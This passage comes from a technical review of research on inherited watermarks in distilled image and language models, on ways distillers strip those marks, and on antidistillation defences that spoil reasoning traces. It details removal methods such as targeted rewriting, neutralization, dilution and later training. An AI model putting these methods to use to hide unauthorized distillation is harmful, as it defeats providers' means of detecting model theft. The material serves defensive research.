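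Rephrased benchmarks and documents contain no conspicuous strings to delete, but a developer could rephrase them again. Jovanović and colleagues did not test Ward against this, and argue that rewriting every document a company collects would be expensive. Sander and colleagues point out that a developer who wants to cheat on a benchmark can avoid detection without rephrasing it, by training the model only to predict the answers, with the questions as context. The model then never learns to predict the marked wording, so the test finds nothing. They designed their method mainly to detect accidental contamination.

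## 2021 to 2026: Image generators trained on another generator's marked images

A company can distil an image generator through its API, much as it would a language model. Sablayrolles and colleagues had already shown that a classifier can carry a trace of marked training images. A student generator produces new images, so a tester with only closed-model access can look for the mark in those. But the mark must survive the student's training. A language model trains directly on the tokens that the watermark favoured, whereas most image generators first convert their training images into another form, which can erase a faint mark.

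### Fingerprints in the training images

Yu, Skripniuk and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Fingerprinting for Generative Models*, found that a generator can inherit a mark from its training images. They studied generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Their aim was to help developers trace fake images back to the models they had released. The developer does the following:

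1. It trains an encoder that hides 100 bits in an image and a decoder that reads them back.
2. It draws one random string of bits, the fingerprint, and hides it in every training image.
3. It trains the generator on these images in the usual way.
4. It runs the decoder on the generator's output and counts the bits that match the fingerprint.

An image unrelated to the fingerprint matches about 50 of its bits. The generators' images matched 93 to 99, and even 75 matches would give a p-value of about 3 in 10 million. Because the fingerprint is drawn at random, this p-value is valid for any single image.

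Two older programs, which hide data by altering the frequencies in JPEG files, left no trace in the generators. The decoded bits were right 51% and 53% of the time. Yu and colleagues suggest that generators learn patterns like those neural networks produce, but not hand-designed ones.

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models*, applied a similar method, which later papers call Recipe, to diffusion models. These learn to remove noise. In training, the algorithm mixes an image x with random noise ε,

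x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε

and the model learns to predict ε from the mixture. The value α_t runs from 1, the clean image, to 0, pure noise. To create a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

The Recipe mark can pass through two generations of models. *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) trained one diffusion model on marked images of 32 × 32 pixels and a second on 50,000 images from the first. At a false positive rate of 1%, it detected the mark in 82.5% of the first model's images and 82.2% of the second's. But when *HMARK* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned an existing model on larger marked images of faces, detection of the Recipe mark fell to chance. The results may differ because a model trained from scratch on marked images has not already learned to produce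 unmarked ones.

### Why latent diffusion models lose most marks

Stable Diffusion and similar systems are latent diffusion models, which add and remove noise in a compressed version of the image. In Stable Diffusion, an encoder reduces the 786,432 numbers of a 512 × 512 colour image to 16,384, and a decoder turns them back into pixels. The compression keeps what matters to the image's appearance and discards much of the fine detail, where a pixel mark is usually embedded.

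Meintz and colleagues tested four marks on Stable Diffusion 2.1:

- **Recipe** hides bits in the pixels of the training images.
- **Stable Signature** adjusts the decoder so that every image it produces contains a string of bits.
- **Tree-Ring** places a pattern in the frequencies of the starting noise. To find it, the tester runs the diffusion process backwards and recovers the noise.
- **PRC** derives the starting noise from a pseudorandom error-correcting code, which the tester also looks for in the recovered noise.

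Compression alone destroyed the Recipe mark. The other three marks survived compression intact, but after a student trained on the marked images, the detectors flagged only 1% of its output, the same as for unmarked images. Meintz and colleagues attribute the loss of these three marks to the noise that training adds to the compressed images. Even training for 800 passes on a single marked image did not transfer any of the marks.

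The Tree-Ring watermark did pass from Stable Diffusion to a student that works directly on pixels, and was detected in 80% of the student's images. This supports the view that training on compressed images is what blocks the transfer. However, the student's images were only 32 × 32 pixels, too small to compete with the teacher's.

At a detection rate of 1%, single images carry no usable mark, but a tester might still find a fainter trace by pooling scores from thousands of images, as radioactivity tests do for text.

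### Generators that produce tokens

Some image generators work more like language models. A tokenizer converts each training image into tokens from a fixed codebook, and the model learns to predict tokens from earlier ones. The RAR models produce one token at a time. The VAR models work from coarse to fine and produce all the tokens for one resolution together, with 680 tokens across all resolutions for a 256 × 256 image. A student can therefore learn a watermark's bias toward certain tokens, as with text.

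Meintz and colleagues adapted the green list to these models and called the result WIAR. The seed for the green list comes from the preceding token in RAR and from the previous resolution in VAR. Each teacher generated 40,000 marked images, and a student of the same design trained on them for ten passes. At a false positive rate of 1%, the test detected the watermark in 90% to 97% of the teachers' images and 29% to 38% of the students'.

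Part of the signal disappears when the tester converts an image back into tokens. For RAR, only about two thirds of the recovered tokens match the ones the model generated. A green-list score depends on both a token and the one before it, so if the errors were independent, only about 44% of positions would keep their score. Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues (2025) had the same problem with their own token-level mark in *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation*, and fine-tuned the tokenizer and its decoder to recover the tokens more consistently.

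The WIAR mark did not pass between RAR and VAR, which use different tokenizers, or from either to Stable Diffusion. A distiller could therefore avoid it by training a different kind of generator. The students began as fully trained models, and their images scored slightly worse on a standard quality measure after the training. The experiment therefore shows that a student can inherit the mark, but not that it would do so while acquiring new abilities.

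### BitMark

Kerner, Meintz and colleagues (2025), in *BitMark for Infinity*, moved the watermark from tokens to bits. Infinity, the image generator they studied, builds each token from 32 bits, so there are about 4.3 billion possible tokens. When they converted its images back into tokens, only 2.4% of the tokens but 77% of the bits were unchanged.

BitMark's green list is the two-bit sequences 01 and 10. At each step, the server adds 2 to the logit of the bit value that differs from the previous bit, which raises a 50% probability to 88%. A single image contains about 336,000 bits, so a modest bias produces a very strong signal. In one test, 57.6% of the sequences in marked images were green, compared with about 50% in unmarked ones, and the average z-score was 88.

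With only 1,000 marked training images, BitMark transferred to another copy of Infinity and to Stable Diffusion 2.1, which had picked up none of the earlier marks. Kerner and colleagues think BitMark survives because it slightly changes every part of the image, including coarse features that compression and noise don't remove. It transferred less well to VAR and barely to RAR.

According to *On the Robustness of Watermarking for Autoregressive Image Generation* (2026), BitMark is meant to let providers recognize their own images and exclude them from later training data. A false positive rate of 1% is acceptable for that, but an accusation needs stronger evidence. The z-score overstates the strength of the evidence because scores for 10,000 unmarked Infinity images had a standard deviation of 1.64 instead of 1. If the scores are roughly normal, a threshold of 4 would flag about 1% of unmarked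 images, rather than the 3 in 100,000 expected with a standard deviation of 1.

The green list is also easy to guess. The main experiments all used the same one, and only a few alternatives worked as well. The provider has to keep the image encoder private, because anyone who had it could test for the mark and try to forge it.

### Shared changes to the whole image

In 2026, a mark in the starting noise also passed to latent diffusion students. Kociszewski, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2026), in *SERUM*, mix the random noise η with a fixed noise pattern A:

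η′ = √(1 − α) · η + √α · A

With α = 0.5, the fixed pattern supplies half of the variance in the starting noise. The marked images look normal, but the pattern slightly shifts shapes and perspective in all of them. A small neural network learns to recognize the effect in the compressed image.

Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated 5,000 marked images for training the students. The researchers tested each student at the point in training where it best predicted unseen images, because a student that had memorized marked images would make the mark seem more likely to pass to students than it is.

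The table compares the main results. In each case, the detector's nominal false positive rate is 1%.

| Mark | Teacher | Student | Student's images detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature, Tree-Ring, PRC | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1% |
| WIAR | VAR | VAR | 36–38% |
| WIAR | RAR | RAR | 29–36% |
| BitMark | Infinity | Infinity | 99.7% |
| BitMark | Infinity | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 98.9% |
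| BitMark | Infinity | VAR | 24–26% |
| BitMark | Infinity | RAR | 3–4% |
| SERUM | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 1.4, lightweight training | 52% |
| SERUM | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 1.4, full training | 77% |
| SERUM | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SANA | 97% |

SERUM and Tree-Ring both mark the starting noise, but only SERUM's watermark passed to latent diffusion students. Their detectors may explain the difference. Tree-Ring's detector has to recover the starting noise, and a student starts from its own unmarked noise. SERUM's detector detects the pattern's effect on the finished image, which a student can copy.

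Li and colleagues' watermark, HMARK, slightly changes the content of an image, for example by making a face look a little older. It is meant for owners of image collections, who run each image through a diffusion model and shift the features in the network's deepest layer. All images with the same secret message receive the same shift, so the change is consistent across the collection a student trains on. After a student had trained on 10,000 marked faces, the detector distinguished its images from those of a model that had not trained on marked images with 98.6% accuracy. The student worked directly on pixels, and Li and colleagues caution that latent diffusion models may require additional training of the watermark.

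Regeneration attacks add noise to an image, or start from pure noise, and then rebuild the picture. How well a mark survives them may help predict whether a latent diffusion student will inherit it. After one such attack, detectors still recognized 92% of BitMark images and over 99% of SERUM images, but only 4% to 18% of WIAR images. A provider could run this check before paying to train a student, though three marks are too few to establish a rule.

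### From marked images to an accusation

Pooling many images can strengthen the evidence in the table, so even a weak mark could give strong evidence. Suppose a student produces 1,000 images and the detector flags 40, as it might for a RAR student with BitMark. At a false positive rate of 1%, a model not trained on marked images would average 10 flags, with a standard deviation of 3.1. The student's 40 is more than nine standard deviations above that average.

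As with the synonym marks, pooling results across images misleads if the true false positive rate is higher than the tester assumes. When Li and colleagues trained a student on the same faces without the mark, HMARK's detector flagged about 6% of its images rather than the expected 1%. Kociszewski and colleagues set SERUM's threshold on clean images, which does not establish its false positive rate on images from innocent students.

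The length of the secret message also limits the evidence. HMARK's main experiments used eight bits, which allow 256 messages. If an innocent model's images always decoded to the same message, they would have a 1 in 256 chance of matching a randomly chosen secret, however many images the tester collected. Longer messages are harder for a student model to inherit. The detector recovered 95% of the bits from the student's images when the message had eight bits, but only 69% when it had 32.

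### SynthID and other marks in wide use

*SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's image watermark. Unlike SynthID-Text, it is added by an encoder after a model has finished its output, so it works with any image generator. Google has applied it to more than ten billion images and video frames. The inheritance experiments above did not include it, so they don't show whether a student would learn it.

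Results for other marks added to finished images are mixed. GANs inherited Yu and colleagues' fingerprints, which also came from a trained encoder. But the tokenizers of VAR and RAR removed the two marks of this kind that Meintz and colleagues tried, RivaGAN and ZoDiac. Kociszewski and colleagues tested a third such mark, TrustMark. A detector still found it in 58% of images after compression, but in only about 1% after mild regeneration. SynthID-Image may be more robust than these marks.

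SynthID-Image can also carry different messages for different models and users. A distiller with many accounts might therefore collect a mixture of messages, as with text marks that carry customer numbers. This would give the student a less consistent pattern to learn than Yu and colleagues' single fingerprint.

A provider can train its own generator to produce a mark, as *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) shows for marks applied to the compressed image. A distiller's student, which isn't deliberately trained to produce the mark, would have to pick it up by accident. Google could test whether students inherit SynthID-Image by training some on marked images and others on unmarked images from the same generator, then comparing how often its detector flags each group's images.

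## 2025 and 2026: How well inherited watermarks survive removal

Most inheritance experiments train the student on the teacher's unaltered outputs. A distiller who knows about the watermark can alter the outputs before training or try to counteract the watermark in the student afterwards. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a student can gain the teacher's abilities this way without inheriting the watermark.

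### Removal before and after training

Their teacher, the 9-billion-parameter chat model GLM-4-9B, wrote 200,000 pairs of questions and answers. The students were Llama 7B and the smaller Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers marked the answers with a strong green list (γ = 0.5, δ = 3) or with SynthID-Text, using windows of zero, one or two tokens. They chose the variant of SynthID-Text that also marks repeated windows, which leaves a stronger trace. They then tried three kinds of removal:

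- **Ordinary rewriting** passes the training data through a paraphrasing model before training.
- **Targeted rewriting** also steers the paraphrasing model away from the tokens that the watermark seems to favour.
- **Neutralization** leaves the training data alone and counteracts the inherited preferences when the finished student writes.

To look for the mark, they scored the students' continuations of web text. The table gives median p-values for the 7B student.

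| Watermark and window | Tokens scored | Unmarked control | No removal | Ordinary rewriting | Targeted rewriting | Neutralization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, none | 3,000 | 0.60 | 3 × 10⁻⁸¹ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Green list, 1 | 30,000 | 0.36 | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Green list, 2 | 1 million | 0.48 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| SynthID-Text, none | 3,000 | 0.999 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.81 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
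| SynthID-Text, 1 | 30,000 | 0.31 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| SynthID-Text, 2 | 1 million | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Targeted rewriting removed all visible evidence of the watermarks, while ordinary rewriting left clear evidence of the two strongest. The last row had little watermark evidence to remove, although the 1B student did inherit that mark (p = 2 × 10⁻³²) and lost it under all three methods. The SynthID-Text test was poorly calibrated, as the control values near 1 show, so the comparison with the control matters more than the p-value.

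Pan and colleagues concluded that neutralization also eliminated the mark, but their figures suggest that a little of it remained. For the green list with a one-token window, the p-value fell from 0.10 at 10,000 tokens to 0.03 at 20,000 and 0.01 at 30,000. The corresponding z-scores of 1.3, 1.8 and 2.2 grow with the square root of the sample size, as they would if a small trace remained. If the trend continued, 300,000 tokens would give a z-score of about 7. The 1B student showed no such trend with this mark.

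### What removal costs the distiller

The next table averages the 7B student's results over the six watermark settings. ARC-Challenge and TruthfulQA are multiple-choice tests, and MT-Bench grades written answers out of ten. The preparation time is for eight Nvidia H800 GPUs, averaged over the watermark settings.

| Student | ARC-Challenge | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
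| Before training | 41.8% | 34.1% | 2.64 | – |
| No removal | 45.1% | 41.5% | 4.10 | – |
| Ordinary rewriting | 42.6% | 40.1% | 3.16 | 31.8 hours |
| Targeted rewriting | 41.0% | 39.4% | 2.71 | 37.1 hours |
| Neutralization | 45.2% | 43.4% | 4.02 | 3.6 hours |

Ordinary rewriting removed about two thirds of the student's gain on MT-Bench, and targeted rewriting removed nearly all of it. The 1B student fell below its starting score, from 2.8 before any training to between 1.3 and 1.9 after ordinary rewriting. Neutralization preserved most of what the student had learned. Pan and colleagues explain that knowledge depends on the wider context, whereas the watermark depends only on the last few tokens, so counteracting the watermark does little damage to the knowledge. Neutralization does slow the student down by 6.8 milliseconds per token, or 3.4 seconds for a 500-token answer.

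The computing cost of rewriting is unlikely to deter a large company. Ordinary rewriting of 200,000 pairs took about 250 GPU-hours. At that rate, rewriting the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in 2026 would take about 20,000 GPU-hours, or $40,000 to $60,000 at an assumed price of $2 to $3 an hour. Rewriting long reasoning traces would cost more.

### Rewritten reasoning traces

The loss of quality may be a weaker deterrent than these results suggest. Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, rewrote reasoning traces before distillation and found no loss of accuracy. They also introduced a more sensitive test for closed models, WM-Basin. It does not count favoured tokens, but compares the directions in which different texts would push a model's parameters during training:

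1. The tester collects about 1,900 answers from the suspect and calculates how training on them would change a small unmarked model, called the probe.
2. The tester repeats the calculation with new text from the teacher, generated once under the real key and once under each of 999 decoy keys.
3. From every result, the tester removes the directions that the outputs of unmarked models have in common.
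4. The tester ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their direction matches the suspect's. The p-value is the real key's rank divided by 1,000.

In the main experiment, student models of 24 designs trained on 1,900 mathematical traces that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had written with the TextSeal watermark. At a threshold of 0.001, WM-Basin detected 79% of the students when the window was one token and 45% when it was three. The 2024 closed-model test detected 29% and 1%, respectively.

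The ranking limits how strong the evidence can be. With 999 decoys, the p-value cannot fall below 0.001, which is too high for a provider that tests many suspects. The false positive rate is also exact only on average over random keys. At a nominal rate of 5%, the median key flagged 4.3% of unmarked cases, but the worst of the 1,000 keys flagged about 25%. In a check of this size, the worst key could flag up to about 14% by chance even if all keys were perfectly calibrated. The provider's advance check of its own key is therefore especially important.

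The researchers rewrote the traces at three strengths and trained 20 students on each version. The table gives the share of students detected with a three-token window at a false positive rate of 5%. In the last two columns, the tester had open-model access and ran either the teacher's original traces or the rewritten ones through the student.

| Rewriting | WM-Basin | 2024 closed-model test | Open model, original traces | Open model, rewritten traces |
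|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 35% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild | 90% | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate | 5% | 5% | 55% | 100% |
| Aggressive | 0% | 0% | 10% | 55% |

Moderate rewriting defeated both closed-model tests. The student still carried some of the watermark signal, but detecting it reliably required the rewritten traces, which only the distiller has. The students' accuracy on school maths also rose from 68–69% to more than 77%. The rewriting model was from the same Qwen family as the student, so it may have made the traces easier to learn from or added some knowledge. Pan and colleagues used a paraphrasing program from 2023, which may partly explain why their rewriting did more harm.

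*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) concluded the opposite, that any removal strong enough to work would also destroy the reasoning. But it tested a different kind of mark, an association of meanings planted in 10% of the traces. Paraphrasing made this mark easier to detect. The result supports marks based on meaning but does not carry over to marks in the choice of tokens.

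### Losses without any attempt at removal

A distiller may weaken an inherited watermark by diluting the marked data with other data. Chang and colleagues varied the marked share while keeping the total at 1,900 traces, using a three-token window. WM-Basin did no better than chance when 10% or less was marked, but detected more than 90% of students once the share reached 75%. In 2024, Sander and colleagues could detect a 10% share with closed-model access, but they used a two-token window and their 10% amounted to 10,000 answers instead of 190 traces. The percentage alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a test will work.

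Lightweight training also weakens the mark, as it did in the 2024 experiments. In LoRA, the rank sets how many parameters are added and trained. WM-Basin detected 16% of students trained at rank 16 and all of those trained at rank 512.

Pan and colleagues found that inherited watermarks were harder to detect when a student learned from two teachers. They trained the student on 100,000 answers from a teacher with a green list and 100,000 from one with SynthID-Text. Compared with training on one teacher, the p-value rose from 4 × 10⁻²⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁹ for the green list and from 7 × 10⁻¹¹ to 0.003 for SynthID-Text. Dilution explains most of this change, which they describe as a collision between watermarks. The green list's z-score fell by about half, from 10.9 to 5.7, and so did its teacher's share of the data. A provider could offset the dilution by scoring about four times as much text.

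When two teachers used opposite green lists, the evidence of the watermark disappeared completely. Independent providers would not choose opposite lists by accident, but even with random keys, each added teacher made detection harder while the student's abilities stayed about the same.

**Translation** replaces the tokens that carry the watermark, so a student trained on translated answers should inherit little of it. *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) studied how translation affects watermarked text, but neither Pan's group nor Chang's trained a student on translations. The closest measurement is the 2024 test of a student trained on watermarked English, which found far weaker evidence in four other languages.

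**Later training on clean text** can defeat a closed-model test. Chang and colleagues trained their students further on 1,900 unmarked traces about programming and science. At a false positive rate of 5%, WM-Basin then flagged only 3% to 6% of the students. After training on 1,206 maths traces in eight languages, it flagged 21% to 33%. Accuracy on school maths rose in both cases. With a one-token window, the older token-counting test did better than WM-Basin after this further training, flagging 39% and 63% of the students in the two cases, so a provider has reason to run both and correct for running two tests.

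With open-model access and the exact distillation traces, the tester still detected at least 92% of these students. The paper's main text presents this as evidence that the watermark survives in the parameters, but its appendix gives a more cautious interpretation, that the students remembered those particular traces. On new prompts, the same test's detection rate was 41 to 87 percentage points lower.

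The loss also depends on the subject. When *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) trained a watermarked model on mathematics, the watermark faded more in its answers to maths questions than in general text. This is awkward for a provider because WM-Basin works best on the subject the student learned from the teacher. With a three-token window and a 1% threshold, it detected 83% of student models trained on maths from their answers to similar maths problems, 4% from their code and 1% from their chat responses.

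The amount of clean data needed to hide a watermark varies. *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) studied records of the steps that AI agents take to complete a task. Detection barely weakened until there was about 60% as much clean data as marked data, and the tester could largely offset further losses by asking more questions. Clean records are expensive to produce because someone has to set up the tasks and discard the failed attempts.

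**Reinforcement learning**, in which the student writes its own answers and receives rewards for good ones, did much less damage. WM-Basin still detected every student at the 5% threshold after training on maths, logic puzzles or instruction following. But these were short runs with only 10 to 20 students each, and they moved the parameters about 11 to 100 times less than the later training on clean text. They do not show that a mark would survive the much longer reinforcement learning a large company might use.

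**Compression** had little effect on detection unless it also made the model much less accurate. Storing each parameter in eight bits or deleting the smallest 10% of parameters lowered WM-Basin's result by at most three percentage points. Four-bit versions were harder to detect, but their accuracy on school maths fell from 71% to between 41% and 56%.

### Careless and careful distillers

These results limit which distillers a provider can detect with a watermark. The provider may still find a trace if a distiller trains on the answers unchanged, perhaps because a reseller supplied them or a competitor is about to release a model. But a distiller who follows the news knows that Claude and Gemini mark their text, and has the money to rewrite it before training. A negative test is therefore weak evidence that no distillation took place.

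*MarkTune* (2025), which trains watermarks into a model's parameters, points out that a distiller without the key cannot directly check whether distillation has removed the watermark. This matters because WM-Basin can still detect the watermark after mild rewriting. However, Pan and colleagues could roughly estimate a watermark's strength without the key. They also found that neutralization did little harm when the teacher had no watermark, so a distiller could apply it as a precaution.

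Pan and colleagues called for stronger defences and recommended that providers use a wider variety of token-level watermarks, so that distillers cannot prepare for a single type. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* found a drawback to strengthening a single watermark when many participants train a model together and a server rejects unusual contributions. A larger green-list bonus left a clearer trace in the model but made the marked contributions easier to filter out.

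*Asking Back* (2026) instead marks how a model behaves in conversation. When a program paraphrased the users' prompts, the share of the teacher's answers with the strong marker fell from 91% to 60%. The paper leaves tests of rewriting the answers themselves, and of attacks designed for this mark, to future work.

*Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers distillers who use the teacher only to grade the student's own answers, and so receive no teacher text to rewrite. The provider secretly adds or subtracts up to 5 points out of 100, depending on whether a good answer uses a preferred style or method of solution. Over many rounds of training, the student learns to use the preferred styles and methods. In the two settings chosen for detection, the test flagged all eight students trained on the altered scores and none of 40 unrelated models.

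In one of those settings, a 30-billion-parameter student chose the preferred methods 15 percentage points more often than an unmarked student. Ordinary later training barely changed this difference, but training on a balanced mix of methods reduced it to 7 points, and reinforcement learning aimed at the mark reduced it to 2. Moving the mark into the scores prevents removal by rewriting, but a distiller who knows what to look for can still remove most of it with further training.

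### Gaps in the evidence for large reasoning models

The largest teacher in Chang and colleagues' experiments had 120 billion parameters, and the largest student had 8.2 billion. They tested rewriting, later training and reinforcement learning only on a 3-billion-parameter student of the 14-billion-parameter teacher, and only with TextSeal. SynthID-Text, the basis of the marks in Claude and Gemini, also passed to students through reasoning traces, but the researchers did not try to remove it or test it with its original four-token window.

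Pan and colleagues tested neutralization on general questions and answers, so its effect on long chains of reasoning is unknown. Neither group tested translating marked reasoning traces or training a student on the outputs of several marked reasoning models. They also did not combine methods, for example by diluting rewritten traces and then applying long reinforcement learning.

Many providers now hide their models' full reasoning. Chang and colleagues note that distillers can use another model to expand the visible answers and summaries into new reasoning traces. Because that model writes most of the text, the student may gain much of the teacher's ability while training on few of the teacher's watermarked tokens. They did not test students trained this way.

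## 2025 and 2026: Making outputs harder to learn from

A provider can test for a watermark only once the student exists, and by then the student's owner may already be selling it. *DOGe* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares watermarks to security cameras, which record a theft without preventing it. In antidistillation, the provider tries to prevent the theft by changing the model's outputs so that they remain useful to readers but teach a student less. Orekondy and colleagues did this for classifiers in 2019 by altering the returned probabilities. A chatbot usually returns only text, so the provider has to alter the words. Most methods alter the reasoning trace, which teaches a student more than the answer alone.

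### Antidistillation sampling

*Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes the sampling step, as a text watermark does. The method uses a small proxy model to estimate how each possible next token would affect an unseen student model. A loss ℓ measures the proxy's errors on a task the provider wants to protect, such as solving maths problems.

Suppose the proxy, with parameters θ, trains for one small step of size η on a token t. The token is bad training data if the loss then rises:

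Δ(t) = ℓ(θ + η∇log p(t; θ)) − ℓ(θ)

Here p(t; θ) is the proxy's probability for the token, and ∇ is the gradient, the direction in parameter space in which a quantity rises fastest. Calculating Δ directly would take a separate training step and evaluation for every token in the vocabulary, at every position of the answer. For a small step, however, Δ(t)/η is approximately the product ∇ℓ(θ) · ∇log p(t; θ), and the order of the two gradients doesn't matter. The server can therefore shift the proxy along g = ∇ℓ(θ) and measure how the token's probability changes:

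Δ̂(t) = [log p(t; θ + εg) − log p(t; θ)] / ε

where ε is a small number. The provider calculates g once and stores both versions of the proxy. The shifted version is slightly worse at the task, so Δ̂ is high for tokens that a worse student would be more likely to write. Each new token costs two extra passes through a small model. The server then draws token t with a probability proportional to

exp(log p_T(t)/τ + λΔ̂(t))

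where p_T is the teacher's probability, τ the temperature and λ the strength of the defence. Suppose the teacher gives two words probabilities of 60% and 40% at τ = 1, and λΔ̂ is −0.5 for the likelier word and +0.5 for the other. Their probabilities become 36% and 64%.

The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, and the proxy and student came from different model families. The teacher still solved 70% of the problems, yet training on its traces left the student less accurate than before distillation. Raising the temperature, a cruder way to spoil the traces, had this effect only once the teacher's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

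A teacher at 70% has already lost a lot of accuracy. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in this range, the student's accuracy drops by about 40% when the teacher's drops by 20%. The traces also become strange. In one example at 82% accuracy, the reasoning was clear but the answer referred to "Stingy Betty". At about 71%, a solution to a problem about a painter's sales opened with repetitions of the word "fiber" and an apology for being unable to help, then gave the correct answer.

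### Distillers who do more than copy

The original experiments assumed that the distiller sends each prompt once and trains on the unaltered replies. Libon's group found that deleting repetitive passages, which requires no further queries, raised the student's accuracy well above the published figure. They argue that a claim of protection means little without details of how many queries and distinct prompts the distiller has and which API features are available.

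A distiller may also continue training the student after distillation. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) distilled small students from traces generated with antidistillation sampling at three strengths. The three settings lowered the teacher's accuracy by a relative 10%, 30% and 86%, and all of them initially weakened the student. But after reinforcement learning on maths problems, the students from the two milder settings performed almost as well as one trained on clean traces, and better than one trained with reinforcement learning alone. Only the strongest setting had a lasting effect on the student, and it made the teacher almost useless.

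The researchers' explanation is that distillation widens the range of problems a student can solve at least occasionally, and reinforcement learning then makes the successful solutions more frequent. If a student solves a problem in only 2% of attempts, it has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, which reinforcement learning can then reward. Spoiled traces can lower the student's accuracy on the first attempt without removing these rare successes.

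### DOGe: retraining the last layer

DOGe, short for defensive output generation, builds the defence into the teacher's parameters. Li and colleagues retrain only the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into logits, and leave the rest unchanged. The training minimizes

L_SFT − λ · (1/N) Σ KL(P ‖ P_i)

L_SFT is the ordinary training error on correct solutions. The sum is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the teacher's next-token probabilities P and those of N proxy students. Subtracting it rewards the teacher for writing what the proxies would not predict. The paper's formula has a plus sign, but the method is described as maximizing the divergence. The second term applies only to the reasoning, to protect the final answer. Once trained, the model needs no extra computation per token.

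In the main experiment, defensive training raised a 7-billion-parameter teacher's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points on school maths and lowered it by 2.4 on a science test. A Llama student's accuracy fell by 9 to 21 points across four benchmarks and a Gemma student's by 20 to 39, although the training had used only maths. The size of these drops is hard to interpret because the paper describes the comparison student both as the untrained model and as one distilled from the undefended teacher. The method is also sensitive to λ, and raising it from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ reduced both teacher and student accuracy to nearly zero.

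Li's group shows one defended trace that mixes languages and makes no sense, and calls it a rare failure. A later comparison found that such problems were more common.

### Rewriting the trace

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) tests two ways to change a teacher's reasoning after the teacher has produced it normally.

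**Gradient-based rewriting** works on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. It repeatedly adjusts them in the direction that most increases a proxy student's loss, while keeping each one close to its starting value, then replaces each one with the nearest real token. It does not change the final answer.

In **instruction-based rewriting**, another language model rewrites the trace. Simply telling it to make the trace unhelpful for distillation worked better than the gradient-based method. To find a stronger instruction, the researchers had a model propose candidates over five rounds and scored each by training three small proxy students on the rewritten traces. The winning instruction was to use "an esoteric, formal, and densely technical lexicon".

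The table shows the students' accuracy, in per cent, after training on the original traces, on traces rewritten with the winning instruction, and on bare answers.

| Student | School maths: original | Rewritten | Answers only | Competition maths: original | Rewritten | Answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 30.1 | 5.9 | 4.2 | 8.2 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.7 | 8.6 | 5.2 | 15.4 | 8.2 | 6.8 |
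| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 44.2 | 13.7 | 10.4 |

Rewriting protected the model almost as well as withholding the reasoning. The rewriting model, which had 120 billion parameters to the teacher's 7 billion, also corrected some of the teacher's mistakes, and the teacher's accuracy on school maths rose from 88.8% to 91.6%. With a rewriter the same size as the teacher, the teacher's accuracy fell slightly to 88.1%, and the 3B student still reached 30.2%. A company protecting its best model would have no larger model to do the rewriting. In the test closest to that situation, the teacher and rewriter each had 120 billion parameters, and the student's accuracy fell from 54.5% to 19.9% while the teacher's hardly changed.

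A language model then graded 150 traces from each method on a scale of 1 to 5:

| Trace | Coherence | Naturalness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.97 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Rewritten, winning instruction | 3.90 | 3.86 | 3.73 |
| Rewritten, plain request | 3.19 | 3.03 | 3.06 |
| Antidistillation sampling | 3.12 | 2.31 | 2.66 |
| DOGe | 2.91 | 2.03 | 2.26 |

The winning instruction's good scores should be treated with some caution, because it includes an explicit direction to obscure the reasoning for non-specialists. A customer checking a calculation might struggle with technical vocabulary that a language model handles easily.

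The defence survived an automatic paraphrasing program from 2021, which damaged the traces further. The researchers did not report asking a strong modern model to put the traces back into plain language. Chang and colleagues raised their student models' accuracy by rewriting watermarked traces, which suggests that a plain-language rewrite could recover much of the traces' lost value for training.

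Other researchers have looked for less damaging changes. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) removes the model's self-talk and moves intermediate conclusions ahead of the steps that support them. This preserves the meaning better, but Ma and colleagues describe its effect on student models as limited. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) alters only a few influential parts of each trace, so that a distiller is less likely to notice the changes. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) argues that evaluations should measure fluency and usefulness as well as the teacher's accuracy, since a correct answer can follow unusable reasoning.

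### Marks designed for students

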